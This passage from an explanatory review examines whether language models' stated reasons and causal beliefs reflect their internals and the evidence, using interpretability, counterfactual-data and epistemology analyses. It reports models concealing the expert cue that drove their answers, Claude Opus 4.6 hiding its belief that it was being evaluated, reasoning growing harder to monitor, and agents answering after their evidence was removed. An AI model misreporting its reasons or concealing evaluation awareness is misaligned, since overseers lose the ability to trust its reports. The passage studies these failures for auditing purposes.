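If removing the shared concepts lowered the assistant's probability of refusing from 90 to 30 per cent, a drop of 0.6, the direct answer would have depended heavily on those concepts. Across five small open models and four sets of questions, removing the same number of other active concepts had almost no effect, even when the researchers matched the size of the change.

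The amount of overlap was only weakly related to the size of the drop. The researchers split the cases at the median twice, once by overlap (how similar the two sets of activations were) and once by the size of the drop. Of the high-overlap cases, 54 per cent had a large drop, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the two were unrelated, a relative increase of only 8 per cent. Some concepts with large causal effects also never appeared in the written reasoning.

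A single score for a model can also be misleading, because the result may depend on which layer is measured. In Llama 3.1 8B, the drop differed by as much as 0.3 between neighbouring layers, while the Qwen3 models gave steadier results.

The concept labels may be unreliable. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different teams mapped the same model and got different concepts, and that one concept that seemed to mean "God" could also respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text. The measured drops are more reliable than the labels. When the researchers changed the settings of the autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, the correlation between the new drops and the old ones was above 0.8.

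The drops may not reveal anything about the reasoning, because the model reads the same question both times and may activate the same concepts whatever it writes in between. The researchers ruled out concepts that only represent the chosen answer and concepts that are active almost everywhere, but a concept tied to the question could still pass both checks.

In this paper, "grounding" refers to causal effects inside the model, so a belief can be grounded without depending on evidence. If the loan assistant falsely believed that short employment causes default, and that belief drove both its reasoning and its decision, the belief would count as well grounded even if no lending record could change it.

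### Looking inside for the cause a model names

In *NeuroFaith*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026) use a second language model to extract the concepts that the first model's explanation presents as important. They then test each concept in the part of the network that matters for the task, and the score is the share of concepts that pass. This score resembles the coverage of stated beliefs and likewise doesn't penalize omissions, but its evidence comes from the model's internals.

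One set of questions requires linking two facts. To say which country the director of the film *Persona* comes from, a model has to get from the film to Ingmar Bergman and from Bergman to Sweden, unless it knows a shortcut. Bhan and colleagues take the name that the model's explanation gives for the middle step. They apply Patchscopes, which turns activations into words, to the layers where earlier research had found such middle steps. They count the explanation as faithful if the name appears in at least one of the resulting descriptions.

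| Model | Correct answers | Faithful explanations, correct answers | Faithful explanations, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 7.1% | 48.4% | 57.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16.6% | 60.8% | 55.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 22.3% | 68.8% | 60.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.2% | 51.1% | 32.6% |

The smallest model's explanations were faithful more often when its answer was wrong. This can happen because the test doesn't require the middle step to be true. If a model identifies the wrong person as the director, and that same person appears in both its activations and its explanation, the explanation still counts as faithful.

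This version of the test shows only that the name is present. The name "Bergman" could be in the activations while the model reaches "Sweden" by a shortcut that doesn't use it, although Bhan and colleagues consider its presence a strong indication that the model uses it. For classification tasks, they instead estimate the causal influence of each concept. A missing name is also ambiguous, because the translation of activations into words may have failed. Similarly, the probes in the grid-world study recovered the agent's position less well after the model had reasoned, even though its moves had improved.

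### Using a cause without naming it

When the loan assistant leaves the postcode out of its explanation, the bank can't tell from the text whether the postcode influenced that explanation. The computation that writes the explanation may not use the postcode at all, so that the assistant makes up a reason from the decision alone. Or the postcode may influence the explanation without appearing in it, perhaps by making it stress financial stability.

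In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) proposes a standard of evidence for telling these stories apart and tests it on a case where the cause is known. The models answered multiple-choice questions that opened with a sentence saying an expert had picked a particular option, which was always wrong. Across 2,116 questions, the sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models. When asked afterwards why they had chosen it, the models credited the expert in only 0.4 to 6.4 per cent of their explanations.

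Under the standard, every internal intervention needs a control that resembles it as closely as possible but carries no information about the cause. Only the difference counts as evidence:

specific effect = effect of the intervention − effect of the matched control

One experiment copied activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation. This moved the word probabilities in the explanation by 0.194 on the study's scale, but activations from a run in which the expert had picked a different option moved them by 0.189. Almost the whole effect came from inserting activations from any other run, so it doesn't show that the explanation uses what drove the answer.

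In another experiment, Eftekharizadeh looked for a direction in the activations that encodes which option the expert picked. In Llama 3.2 3B, the fit was excellent, with an R² of about 0.95. Erasing that direction shifted the word probabilities at the start of the explanation only 0.28 per cent as much as changing the expert's pick would. This effect was still clearly larger than that of erasing a random direction with similar statistical properties. Eftekharizadeh also fitted a direction by the same procedure after scrambling the labels for the expert's picks, and erasing that direction reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect.

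A fourth model, Llama 3.2 1B, met the standard on one measure. But the intervention changed its activations roughly three to twelve times as much as the controls did, so the size of the change could explain the result.

These results don't show that the explanations ignore the expert. The failed control means the experiment hasn't established a causal link, but the expert could still influence the explanations through a part of the network that nobody tested. It is still unknown which of the two accounts is true for these models.

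Researchers could also apply this standard to the concept-removal study through a further check. They would find the concepts that a direct answer shares with reasoning about an unrelated question, or with deliberately irrelevant reasoning about the same question, and remove them. If this caused an equally large drop, the original drop would not be evidence that the model's own reasoning mattered.

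### How reliable the internal tools are now

Tools that put activations into words are improving, but their training doesn't guarantee that the words are true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of a language model together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions.

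Even so, the tool helped auditors discover cases where Claude Opus 4.6 believed that it was being evaluated but didn't say so. The auditors found these cases before Anthropic released the model, and confirmed them by other methods. In CHIVE's experiments, however, the same kind of tool didn't help predict which edits would change a model's behaviour. Both results would make sense if the descriptions these tools produce show what a model represents better than they show what caused a particular action.

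These tools are increasingly needed because newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore shifted from trying to explain networks completely to safety work that should produce results within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Anthropic already runs some monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

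Some researchers are more hopeful about explaining networks in full. *I Can See Everything* (2026), a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses a claim by Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire that most neurons in large language models have one main job. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent did. Mowshowitz considers this work important but doubts that it will soon make networks fully understandable. In any case, the bank could learn from a dictionary of neurons only that the assistant represents the postcode. To show that the decision or the explanation uses the postcode, it would need an intervention with a proper control.

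## How can an explanation be fully consistent and still have no basis in the evidence?

A model can pass every test described so far with a belief that was never checked against evidence. Suppose someone picks a belief about what causes what, without looking at any evidence, and builds a model that truthfully reports that belief whenever asked and always acts on it. The model's statements and actions will agree perfectly because both come from the same belief, but neither will depend on the facts.

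Suppose the loan assistant believes that long employment prevents default. It estimates the risk of default at 10 per cent for anyone with at least five years in their job and 50 per cent for everyone else, ignoring income and postcode. The bank has told it to refuse whenever the risk is at least one third, because approving a defaulter costs twice as much as refusing someone who would have repaid. So it approves everyone with long employment and refuses everyone else. When a refused applicant asks why, it answers that she has been in her job for only two years, that short employment leads to default, and that her income and postcode played no part.

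That is an accurate account of the decision. But the bank has records of 1,000 past loans, half of them to borrowers with long employment, and 30 per cent of the borrowers in each half defaulted. (Assume that the two halves are alike in every other way, so that a difference between them would show the effect of employment.)

### Replacing the records

The bank measures fidelity by changing one entry at a time. Changing employment from long to short on every form lowers the approval rate from 100 per cent to zero, while changing income or postcode has no effect on it. The assistant names employment as a cause in every explanation and never names the other two, so the correlation between an entry's effect and how often the assistant names it as a cause is 1.

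The bank then gives the assistant two other sets of records and repeats the tests. In the reversed set, borrowers with long employment default more often. In the matching set, they default less often, by exactly as much as the assistant believes.

| | No link | Reversed link | Matching link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default rate in the records, long / short employment | 30% / 30% | 50% / 10% | 10% / 50% |
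| Risk the assistant states, long / short employment | 10% / 50% | 10% / 50% | 10% / 50% |
| Fidelity | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stated beliefs about its decisions that hold | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Real causes it names | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Choices that fit its stated risk | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Avoidable cost per applicant | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0 |

None of the consistency scores moves. This would be true of any such score, however clever, because it has the form:

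score = f(statements, actions)

The score depends only on what the assistant says and does, and the records affect neither. Editing the assistant's written reasoning wouldn't show that its explanation has no basis in the records either. If the bank changed the written risk from 50 per cent to 10 per cent, the assistant would approve the loan, as a model that follows its reasoning should.

The avoidable cost does change, because it compares the assistant's decisions with the best ones for the borrowers in the records. But a low cost doesn't show that the assistant's beliefs are based on evidence. With the matching records the cost is zero, and the assistant behaves exactly like one that had worked out the same figures from those records. We could tell the two apart only by changing the records.

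The bank might also have trouble seeing the cost. If the no-link records describe its current applicants, 30 per cent of approved borrowers will default instead of the predicted 10, so the bank will know something is wrong. But it will never find out whether the refused applicants would have repaid, so it can't tell from the assistant's decisions that employment makes no difference.

### Why the tests of belief don't catch it

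The assistant passes the sufficiency test, because its stated risk settles every decision and its choices therefore add no information about the outcome:

P(default | stated risk, decision) = P(default | stated risk)

In the no-link records, 500 borrowers have a stated default risk of 50 per cent. The assistant refuses all of them, so knowing that it refused a borrower doesn't help predict whether he defaults. The equation would still hold if the assistant approved one in ten of them at random, because the approved and refused borrowers would default at the same rate. The true default rate in this group is 30 per cent, so the stated risk is wrong, but the test doesn't compare the two.

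An assistant that had learned more about what predicts default would be more likely to fail the test. If it had learned that income predicts default, and used income in its decisions without adjusting the risk it reported, its refusals would contain information about default that the reported risk left out. The employment assistant passes because it has learned nothing about default that its reported risk omits.

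It also passes the monotonicity test, since its refusal rate rises from zero to 100 per cent as the stated risk rises from 10 to 50 per cent. It gives half the borrowers a 10 per cent risk and the other half a 50 per cent risk, which implies an overall default rate of 30 per cent, the true rate in all three sets of records. A bank that checked only the predicted number of defaults would find it correct.

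Researchers designed these tests to check whether a model holds the belief it reports, and this assistant does. It is like Bortolotti's shopper Sylvia, who correctly explained why she chose the stockings even though she was wrong about the stockings themselves.

### Grounded but inconsistent

An assistant's stated beliefs can also be grounded in the evidence but fail to match its decisions. Suppose another assistant says that employment matters and cites it in every explanation when given the matching records, but withdraws the claim when given the no-link records. It makes all its decisions by postcode and never mentions this. Its stated beliefs are grounded, but its fidelity with the matching records is −0.5 because it names a cause that has no effect on its decisions and omits the only one that does.

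A bank that compared the two assistants by fidelity or coverage would choose the employment assistant. But the bank might do better with the postcode assistant, if it used only that assistant's risk estimates and applied the one-third rule itself, because those estimates reflect the bank's records. The bank could learn nothing from the employment assistant's estimates.

Some models in STOCKTAKE, the stock-management simulation, failed similarly, diagnosing a problem correctly and then ordering badly. A model's actions can also be based on evidence when its statements aren't. For example, it might learn from the records whom to refuse, but give every applicant the same generic explanation.

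### Coherentism and the isolation objection

Philosophers have long debated a similar problem in people. We usually justify a belief by citing other beliefs, which need justifying in turn. Foundationalists think the chain ends in beliefs that don't get all their support from other beliefs, such as beliefs about what we are experiencing now. Coherentists deny this and typically hold that justification depends only on how a person's beliefs relate to one another, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology* calls coherentism a minority position among philosophers who study knowledge.

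Laurence BonJour developed a leading version of the coherence theory of justification in his 1985 book *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge*. On his account, a system of beliefs is more coherent if it contains no contradictions, its probabilities fit together, many strong inferences connect its parts, it doesn't split into unrelated subsystems, and it leaves few anomalies unexplained. The employment assistant's small set of beliefs does well by these standards: short employment leads to default, and this applicant has short employment, so she will probably default and the bank should refuse her.

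BonJour also stated the main objection to his own view, known as the isolation or input objection. If only the relations between beliefs matter, a system could count as knowledge while being "utterly out of contact with the world that it purports to describe". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who believes he is climbing a mountain and whose beliefs all fit his experience. If his experience changes to that of sitting in an opera house during *La Bohème*, but his beliefs stay fixed, he still thinks he is climbing, and his beliefs are as coherent as before. Replacing the loan records likewise changes the assistant's evidence while leaving its beliefs coherent.

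BonJour replied that observation can enter a coherent system through beliefs that occur to us without inference. *Supplement to Hauptli's Lectures on BonJour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (Hauptli, 2013) describes the book's example of someone who looks at a desk and finds himself believing that there is a red book on it. Something outside his system of beliefs caused this belief, but other beliefs inside the system justify it. He believes that it came to him spontaneously, that viewing conditions are good, and that visual beliefs of this kind are usually true in such conditions. Under BonJour's "Observation Requirement", a system of beliefs about the world must include the belief that some of its spontaneous beliefs are reliable.

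BonJour wrote that this requirement guarantees "at least apparent input from the world". Hauptli objects that apparent input isn't enough. Susan Haack had already argued in *Coherentism Discomposed* (1992) that the requirement can be read in two ways. One is compatible with coherentism but doesn't guarantee any input, and the other guarantees input but is no longer coherentist. BonJour gave up coherentism in *Haack on Justification and Experience* (1997). An invented system can include the beliefs that observations occur and that they are reliable, so coherence alone provides only a "semblance" of input. He still expected the right theory to have a large coherentist component.

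A model can easily produce this semblance. Suppose the employment assistant adds that it consulted the lending records and usually reads such records correctly. These claims make its system more coherent by BonJour's standards, because they support its earlier claims, but no information has come in from the records. An auditor therefore shouldn't treat an explanation as grounded just because it cites evidence.

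BonJour also presumes that people are approximately right about what they believe, and his account of observation depends on this. Auditors can't presume the same of models, because the experiments on fidelity and coverage show that models often misreport what drives their decisions.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that coherentists could answer the objection by counting experiences among the things that have to fit together. Similarly, the bank can require the assistant's beliefs to agree with the records as well as with its actions. The assistant would then fail if the records showed no link or a reversed one, but it would still pass if they matched its beliefs, although it had never used the records.

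### Holding a belief because of the evidence

The assistant still lacks a basing relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* defines this as the relation between a belief and a reason for which someone holds it. A person can have excellent evidence for a belief but hold it for other reasons. Philosophers generally think such a belief isn't justified, even if it is true.

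In an example by Keith Lehrer, a superstitious lawyer believes that his client is innocent of a murder because of a card reading. He then finds in the evidence a complicated argument that proves the client's innocence, and he sees that it works. But the crime is so gruesome that the argument alone could not have convinced him. Lehrer thought that the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman disagreed, because the belief came solely from the cards. The assistant is in the lawyer's position when it has the matching records, because it can quote figures that support its belief but would believe the same thing without them.

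Philosophers disagree about what basing consists of, and some accounts suit models better than others. On Kevin McCain's interventionist account, a belief is based on a reason, roughly, if the reason directly causes it, so changing the reason would change the belief. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) describes a dispositional account, on which the person must be disposed to revise or give up the belief if they lose the reason. The bank can test for both conditions by changing or removing the records, and both accounts are close to grounding as defined at the start.

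On other accounts, a person bases a belief on a reason if the reason seems good to them, or if they would cite it in defence of the belief. These accounts are poor guides for a model, because it can learn from human writing to cite good reasons for almost anything. The assistant could meet the standard by quoting records that had not influenced it.

A reason can also cause a belief without supporting it. Alvin Plantinga imagines being so surprised to see someone that he drops his tea, scalds his leg and comes to believe that his leg hurts. The sight helped to cause the belief but is no evidence for it. The assistant might likewise grow more confident whenever the bank gives it a longer file, whatever the file contains. Experiments that change the evidence therefore need to check whether the belief moves in the direction the new evidence supports.

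Real models differ from the constructed assistant because their beliefs come from training text, which may include sound research on lending. Most people can't remember how they learned that tigers are native to Asia, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they still seem justified in believing it. A model's belief about employment could likewise rest on good evidence from training, even if the bank's records have no effect on it. Those records still matter because the bank's borrowers may differ from those in the research.

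Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, define grounding by accuracy instead. They call an AI system grounded in a setting if its internal model assigns the right probabilities to the outcomes of each decision it could make. With the matching records, the employment assistant could meet this standard by luck.

Even an accurate model can hold causal beliefs that its evidence doesn't settle. In one of Bellot and colleagues' examples, a medical AI has learned exactly how two treatments affect a disease and patients' blood pressure. Doctors then give the patients another drug that keeps their blood pressure at a healthy level. The first treatment now succeeds 80 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent. But a different internal model, which fits all the earlier observations equally well, predicts 40 per cent for the first and 80 per cent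 for the second, so an AI with that model would choose the worse treatment. No one could have told from the AI's earlier behaviour which model it had.

### Explanations that fit the action but not the measurements

Chacón Sartori looked for coherent but wrong explanations in Claude Opus 4.5 on two tasks where success can be measured, using GPT-5.2 as a check. In each round, the model received measurements, stated a hypothesis about what was limiting performance, chose one change and received the result.

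In the compiler task, the model tried to speed up ten small benchmark programs by choosing among 12 hints to the compiler, the software that turns source code into machine instructions. It saw only indirect signs of what the hardware was doing, such as how often the processor failed to find data in its fast memory (a cache miss). In the hyperparameter task, the model chose among 24 possible changes to the settings that control how a small image-recognition network learns, and it could see directly how well training was going.

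| | Compiler | Hyperparameters |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that improved the result | 72% | 60% |
| Hypotheses that matched the measurements | 41% | 90% |
| Gap, in percentage points | +31 | −30 |

For one benchmark program, the model recommended processing several numbers at once to reduce cache misses. The program ran up to 1.3 per cent faster, but the cache-miss rate stayed at about 22.2 per cent throughout the ten rounds, so the speed-up must have had another cause. In the hyperparameter task, the model correctly blamed unstable training on a change of training algorithm. It then capped the size of the gradients that drive each update, and the network's error rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

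Chacón Sartori calls the pattern a coherence paradox, because the explanations sound equally coherent whether the explanation or the action is wrong. Of the two results, the compiler one is closer to the employment assistant, since the stated reason fits the action but not the measurements. However, the study scores whether each hypothesis was right, which doesn't show whether the model would have proposed it regardless of the measurements.

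The paper also argues that models lack a basing relation between their explanations and their actions. Epistemologists normally use the term for the link from reasons to beliefs. The failed remedy doesn't establish this. Capping gradients is a common response to unstable training, so the model may have acted on its diagnosis even though the remedy didn't work. To show that the action didn't depend on the diagnosis, a researcher would have to change the diagnosis and see whether the action stayed the same.

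The paper sorts agents into five profiles according to whether they have coherence, grounding and basing. The employment assistant fits none of them. It is coherent and acts because of what it believes, but its belief has no grounding. This combination may be harder to notice than the ones the paper lists, because the assistant's explanation really is linked to its action.

The large number of runs also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The compiler task had more than 4,000 program runs, but these covered only ten programs, with each configuration repeated 20 times. The hyperparameter task used a single small network for ten rounds, so its rates may represent six and nine successes out of ten. The two gaps differ by 61 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 33 to 91.

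The two tasks differ in more than what the model could observe. For example, programmers have built up decades of advice on speeding up code, and the hyperparameter task offered twice as many options. Chacón Sartori accepts that two tasks can show such a reversal is possible, but not how common it is. Because the model had to fill in a fixed format, the paper also assumes that the explanations were coherent and doesn't measure this. In a side experiment that varied how many past rounds the model could see, its actions succeeded at most 33 per cent of the time on average, which is hard to reconcile with the 72 per cent in the main result.

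### When repeated answers agree on a mistake

People often ask a model the same question several times and trust an answer it repeats. The employment assistant would also pass this check, since it gives the same applicant the same decision every time.

In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) tested how far such trust is justified. Four models each answered 200 questions ten times. Each question required facts from more than one Wikipedia passage, and the models could search for passages and read them before answering. Mehta counts a model as consistent on a question if its ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, and as inconsistent if they followed four or more.

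| Model | Questions handled consistently | Correct when consistent | Correct when inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 155 of 200 | 86.4% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5 | 141 of 200 | 85.9% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 122 of 200 | 86.5% | 41.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61 of 200 | 82.3% | 64.7% |

Consistency usually went with correctness, but not on the hardest questions. On 36 questions, the four models' average accuracy was below 40 per cent. Models handled one of these questions consistently in 61 cases, and the scoring program marked the model's most common answer wrong in 52 of them. About 30 per cent of those 52 were scoring errors, such as rejecting "Kelly Osbourne" because the expected answer was "Kelly Lee Osbourne". That leaves about 36 real mistakes, or roughly 60 per cent of the consistent cases.

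Mehta chose the hard questions because these same models mostly got them wrong, so this rate doesn't apply to consistent answers in general. Across all 200 questions, the models were consistent but wrong on 5.5 to 10 per cent.

Repeating a question can't expose a mistake that the model makes every time. Taking the majority answer from three runs raised accuracy by at most two percentage points. Consistent mistakes made up 61 per cent of the errors by Claude, the most consistent model, and 25 per cent of Llama's, so Claude's errors were the hardest to detect by asking again.

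Consistency and correctness are linked partly because easy questions produce both. After Mehta adjusted for difficulty, the link weakened but remained for every model except Claude, which was consistent and correct so often that there was little variation to explain. With more lenient answer matching, consistent cases did better than inconsistent ones by 9 to 16 points even on the hard questions. Answering only when three runs agreed raised the accuracy of Claude, GPT-5 and Llama from between 74 and 82 per cent to about 88 per cent, but left 38 to 46 per cent of questions unanswered. It barely changed Gemini's accuracy.

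How strongly agreement between runs supports an answer probably depends on why the runs agree. Mehta's models could look up passages in every run, and a clear passage would lead most runs to the same correct answer. The employment assistant's runs agree because they all start from the same unchecked belief, so more runs would add no support. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rival to coherentism in which coherence can strengthen a belief only if something else already gives it some justification. Similarly, agreement between runs seems to add support only if the individual runs draw on the evidence.

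## Do models' causal claims follow the evidence they are given?

Comparing the employment assistant's statements with its actions could not show that it ignored the bank's records. To measure grounding, researchers have to compare a model's claims with the evidence it was given. They can build a simulation with a hidden mechanism and check whether the model's claims come to match it, alter the evidence and check whether the claims change, or read the model's written record of its work and mark which observations led it to which conclusions.

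### A laboratory with a hidden mechanism

*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulated laboratory in which language models investigate crystals. A hidden structural causal model links properties such as temperature and pressure to one another and to the crystal's resonance frequency. The simulation draws new equations at random for every episode, so a language model cannot have learned the answer in training.

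The language model first sees a few earlier measurements. It can then adjust one property of one crystal at a time and observe what else changes. Finally, it has to predict the frequency of a second crystal, which follows the same equations but has different property values. Each adjustment shifts a property's base value without replacing its whole equation, so the property's causes still influence it.

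At every step, the language model writes down its current hypothesis in a fixed format, with a list of causal arrows, an equation for the frequency and the coefficients. A program compares this with the hidden mechanism. One of the main scores is edge F1:

precision = correct arrows named / all arrows named

recall = correct arrows named / all true arrows

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

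Suppose the true graph has four arrows: pH to temperature, temperature to pressure, temperature to frequency, and pressure to frequency. An answer with only the last two has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. Adding a false arrow from pH to frequency lowers the precision to 0.67 and the F1 to 0.57.

The table shows how GPT-5.2, set to high reasoning effort, did on graphs with six variables.

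| Evidence | Correct predictions | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 observations | 92% | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| 5 observations and up to 20 interventions | 80% | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Up to 20 interventions | 82% | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

Yang and colleagues' conclusion that models often predict correctly without having discovered the mechanism is too harsh for the first row. Every arrow GPT-5.2 named was correct, and it found all the arrows into the frequency, with the right coefficients. Those arrows were enough for the prediction, as were the two out of four that the model in the example named. GPT-5.2 left out the arrows among the other properties, and observations alone often can't settle their directions. Models without interventions are also instructed in the prompt to be explicit about what remains ambiguous, so a short list may be the response that best fits the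 evidence.

The runs without observations are harder to explain. On graphs with four variables, GPT-5.2 predicted every frequency correctly after at most three interventions, but its F1 for the arrows into the frequency was only 0.32. It couldn't have calculated the right answer every time from hypotheses that poor. It may have used information that it left out of its logged hypotheses, or it may have logged a nearly correct graph in about a third of the runs and nothing that the program could score in the rest. The second possibility would also explain why precision and recall are almost equal in these runs.

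Models can also rank differently on prediction and on mechanism. In the seven-variable case, Qwen3.5 with reasoning predicted 36 per cent of frequencies correctly, against 16 per cent for GPT-5-mini, but GPT-5-mini did better on mechanism, with an F1 of 0.52 against 0.39.

GPT-5-mini's failures had a simpler cause. In failed runs, its final hypothesis usually contradicted measurements it had already collected, and it stopped with about half its interventions unused. Adding a step in which it checked its hypothesis against its data raised its accuracy on four-variable graphs from 48 to 60 per cent. That is six more correct out of 50 graphs, with one run each, so part of the gain could be luck. The prompt may have contributed to the failures, since it includes instructions to carry the last hypothesis forward, to keep known coefficients unless new evidence contradicts them, and not to fit the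 equation to the data.

These scores only measure whether a hypothesis is correct. But because the equations are random, a model is very unlikely to reach a correct hypothesis without using the data. A wrong hypothesis is less informative, because the model might have used the data but misread it.

### Withdrawing and reversing the evidence

A model may be able to answer questions about real data from its training, without using the data. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) tested this on 18 multiple-choice questions that come with files on gene activity in individual cells. One question asks which of four genes researchers used to identify endothelial cells (the cells that line blood vessels) in the human hamstring tendon. The answer is PECAM1.

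Zhang and Li made three altered versions of the files for each question. A harmless edit shuffles the order of cells and genes and renames samples. A withdrawal removes the evidence for the answer, here by deleting PECAM1. A reversal makes the data support another option, here by swapping PECAM1's values with those of a muscle gene, PAX7. For every question, they chose a statistic in advance and recalculated it on each version to confirm which answer the data supported. They also had to clean the files, because one agent had detected a swap from an old file name left in a header.

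They define three measures:

- invariance is the share of runs in which a harmless edit leaves the answer unchanged
- responsiveness to withdrawal is the share in which the agent changes its answer or reports that the data can't support one
- responsiveness to reversal is the share in which the agent switches to the option that the reversed data support

Evidence-grounded accuracy is the share of runs in which the agent answers correctly on the original data and responds to both the withdrawal and the reversal. "Credit" is the score an agent still gets after the withdrawal when graded against the original answer key. The table gives percentages. The Claude models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code and the GPT models in OpenAI's Codex. Biomni, a biomedical agent, ran on Claude Sonnet 5.

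| Agent | Accuracy | Accuracy without data | Invariance | Reports missing evidence | Credit after withdrawal | Follows reversal | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98 | 85 | 98 | 41 | 85 | 59 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 89 | 100 | 31 | 89 | 52 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 74 | 94 | 31 | 56 | 72 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100 | 81 | 98 | 31 | 81 | 65 | 33 |
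| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94 | 80 | 94 | 37 | 78 | 63 | 35 |
| Biomni | 100 | – | 94 | 28 | 72 | 67 | 39 |

Across the three models in Claude Code, 77 per cent of the credit remained after the evidence was withdrawn. When the evidence was reversed, these models changed their answer to match in 61 per cent of runs and kept their original answer in 30 per cent. Invariance was high, so random variation explains little of this.

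On the hamstring question, all 16 runs chose PECAM1 with the original data, and all 16 still chose it after Zhang and Li deleted the gene from the files. Opus 5.5 noticed that the gene was missing but picked it anyway as "the only option left". Only Haiku 4.5's three runs reported that the question couldn't be answered from the data. After the swap, five of the 16 runs switched to PAX7.

Haiku was the least accurate agent but had the highest evidence-grounded accuracy. Part of its lead comes from changing its answer after evidence was withdrawn without reporting that anything was missing. When the measure also requires that report, every agent scores between 17 and 28 per cent. The ranking is also uncertain because there were only 18 questions. For example, the 95 per cent interval for Opus 5.5's response to reversals runs from 39 to 80 per cent.

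The question format accounts for much of the credit that models kept after the data were withdrawn. An agent that has to choose one of four options can reasonably rule out three and pick the fourth. When Zhang and Li added an option saying the data were insufficient, the Claude models chose it in 57 per cent of runs with the data withdrawn and never in runs with the original data. The credit they kept after withdrawal fell from 77 to 31 per cent.

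### When is it reasonable to keep the answer?

A belief can be grounded and still survive contrary evidence. Imagine a loan assistant that is 90 per cent sure that long employment prevents default. If that is true, it expects 10 per cent of borrowers with long employment to default, and if it is false, 30 per cent. The bank shows it ten such borrowers, three of whom defaulted. Bayes' rule gives its new odds:

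new odds = old odds × P(evidence if the belief is true) / P(evidence if it is false)

The old odds are 9 to 1. Three defaults out of ten are 0.215 times as likely if the belief is true as if it is false, so the new odds are about 1.9 to 1, or 66 per cent. The assistant should still say that employment matters, but with less confidence. If the bank shows it six defaults among 20 borrowers, its confidence should drop to 29 per cent and its answer should change. A test that records only whether the answer changed would count it as a failure when the assistant reasonably kept its answer after the first ten borrowers.

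In biology, the prior evidence can be much stronger. Someone who has read many studies that use PECAM1 to mark endothelial cells would suspect mixed-up labels in a file that pointed to PAX7 instead. In another reversal, Claude Sonnet 5 found that a gene typical of the eye's rod cells was most active in cone cells, concluded that the column looked mis-annotated, and answered "rods" from known biology. Its suspicion was right, because Zhang and Li had moved the values. The hamstring question also asks which gene researchers used, which editing a file doesn't change.

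Agents had less reason to trust prior knowledge over the file when a reversal looked biologically ordinary, such as a shift in the proportions of cell types, but they still followed only 67 per cent of these reversals. Most runs that kept the original answer after a reversal didn't mention a conflict, though the agents do seem to have noticed one. Only 13 per cent of all runs that kept the original answer claimed that the data fully supported it, compared with 84 per cent of the runs that followed the reversal.

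To test the effect of prior knowledge, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names in ten questions with meaningless codes. The Claude models' accuracy without data fell from 87 to 27 per cent, close to guessing, while their accuracy with data barely changed. With the codes, these models followed 93 per cent of reversals, up from 58 per cent. The two GPT models changed in the same way. So the models could read the reversed evidence, and their knowledge of the genes probably led them to answer against it. The bank could run the same check by renaming "length of employment" to "factor B" in its records before asking the assistant what predicts default.

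An answer can also follow the evidence and still be wrong. In one of four additional problems with synthetic data, Opus 5.5 estimated the difference between two groups as 1.87, and as −1.87 after the researchers swapped the groups. The true values were 2.40 and −2.40, so neither estimate earned credit on the benchmark.

Fixed answer keys can penalise answers that follow the evidence. On the cell questions, a run that followed a reversal scored lower than one that ignored it nearly nine times in ten. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6-Sol also penalised answers that followed the evidence when they graded the agents' work using the original key. Their grading improved greatly when they were prompted to mark down any answer that the agent's own analysis didn't support.

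### Tracing evidence through written records

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, looked for signs that what agents write as they work is based on evidence. They ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific domains, such as running molecular simulations and identifying unknown ions in a solution. They report that agents ignored evidence in 68 per cent of traces (the full records of an agent's messages and results) and revised a belief because it was refuted in 26 per cent of them.

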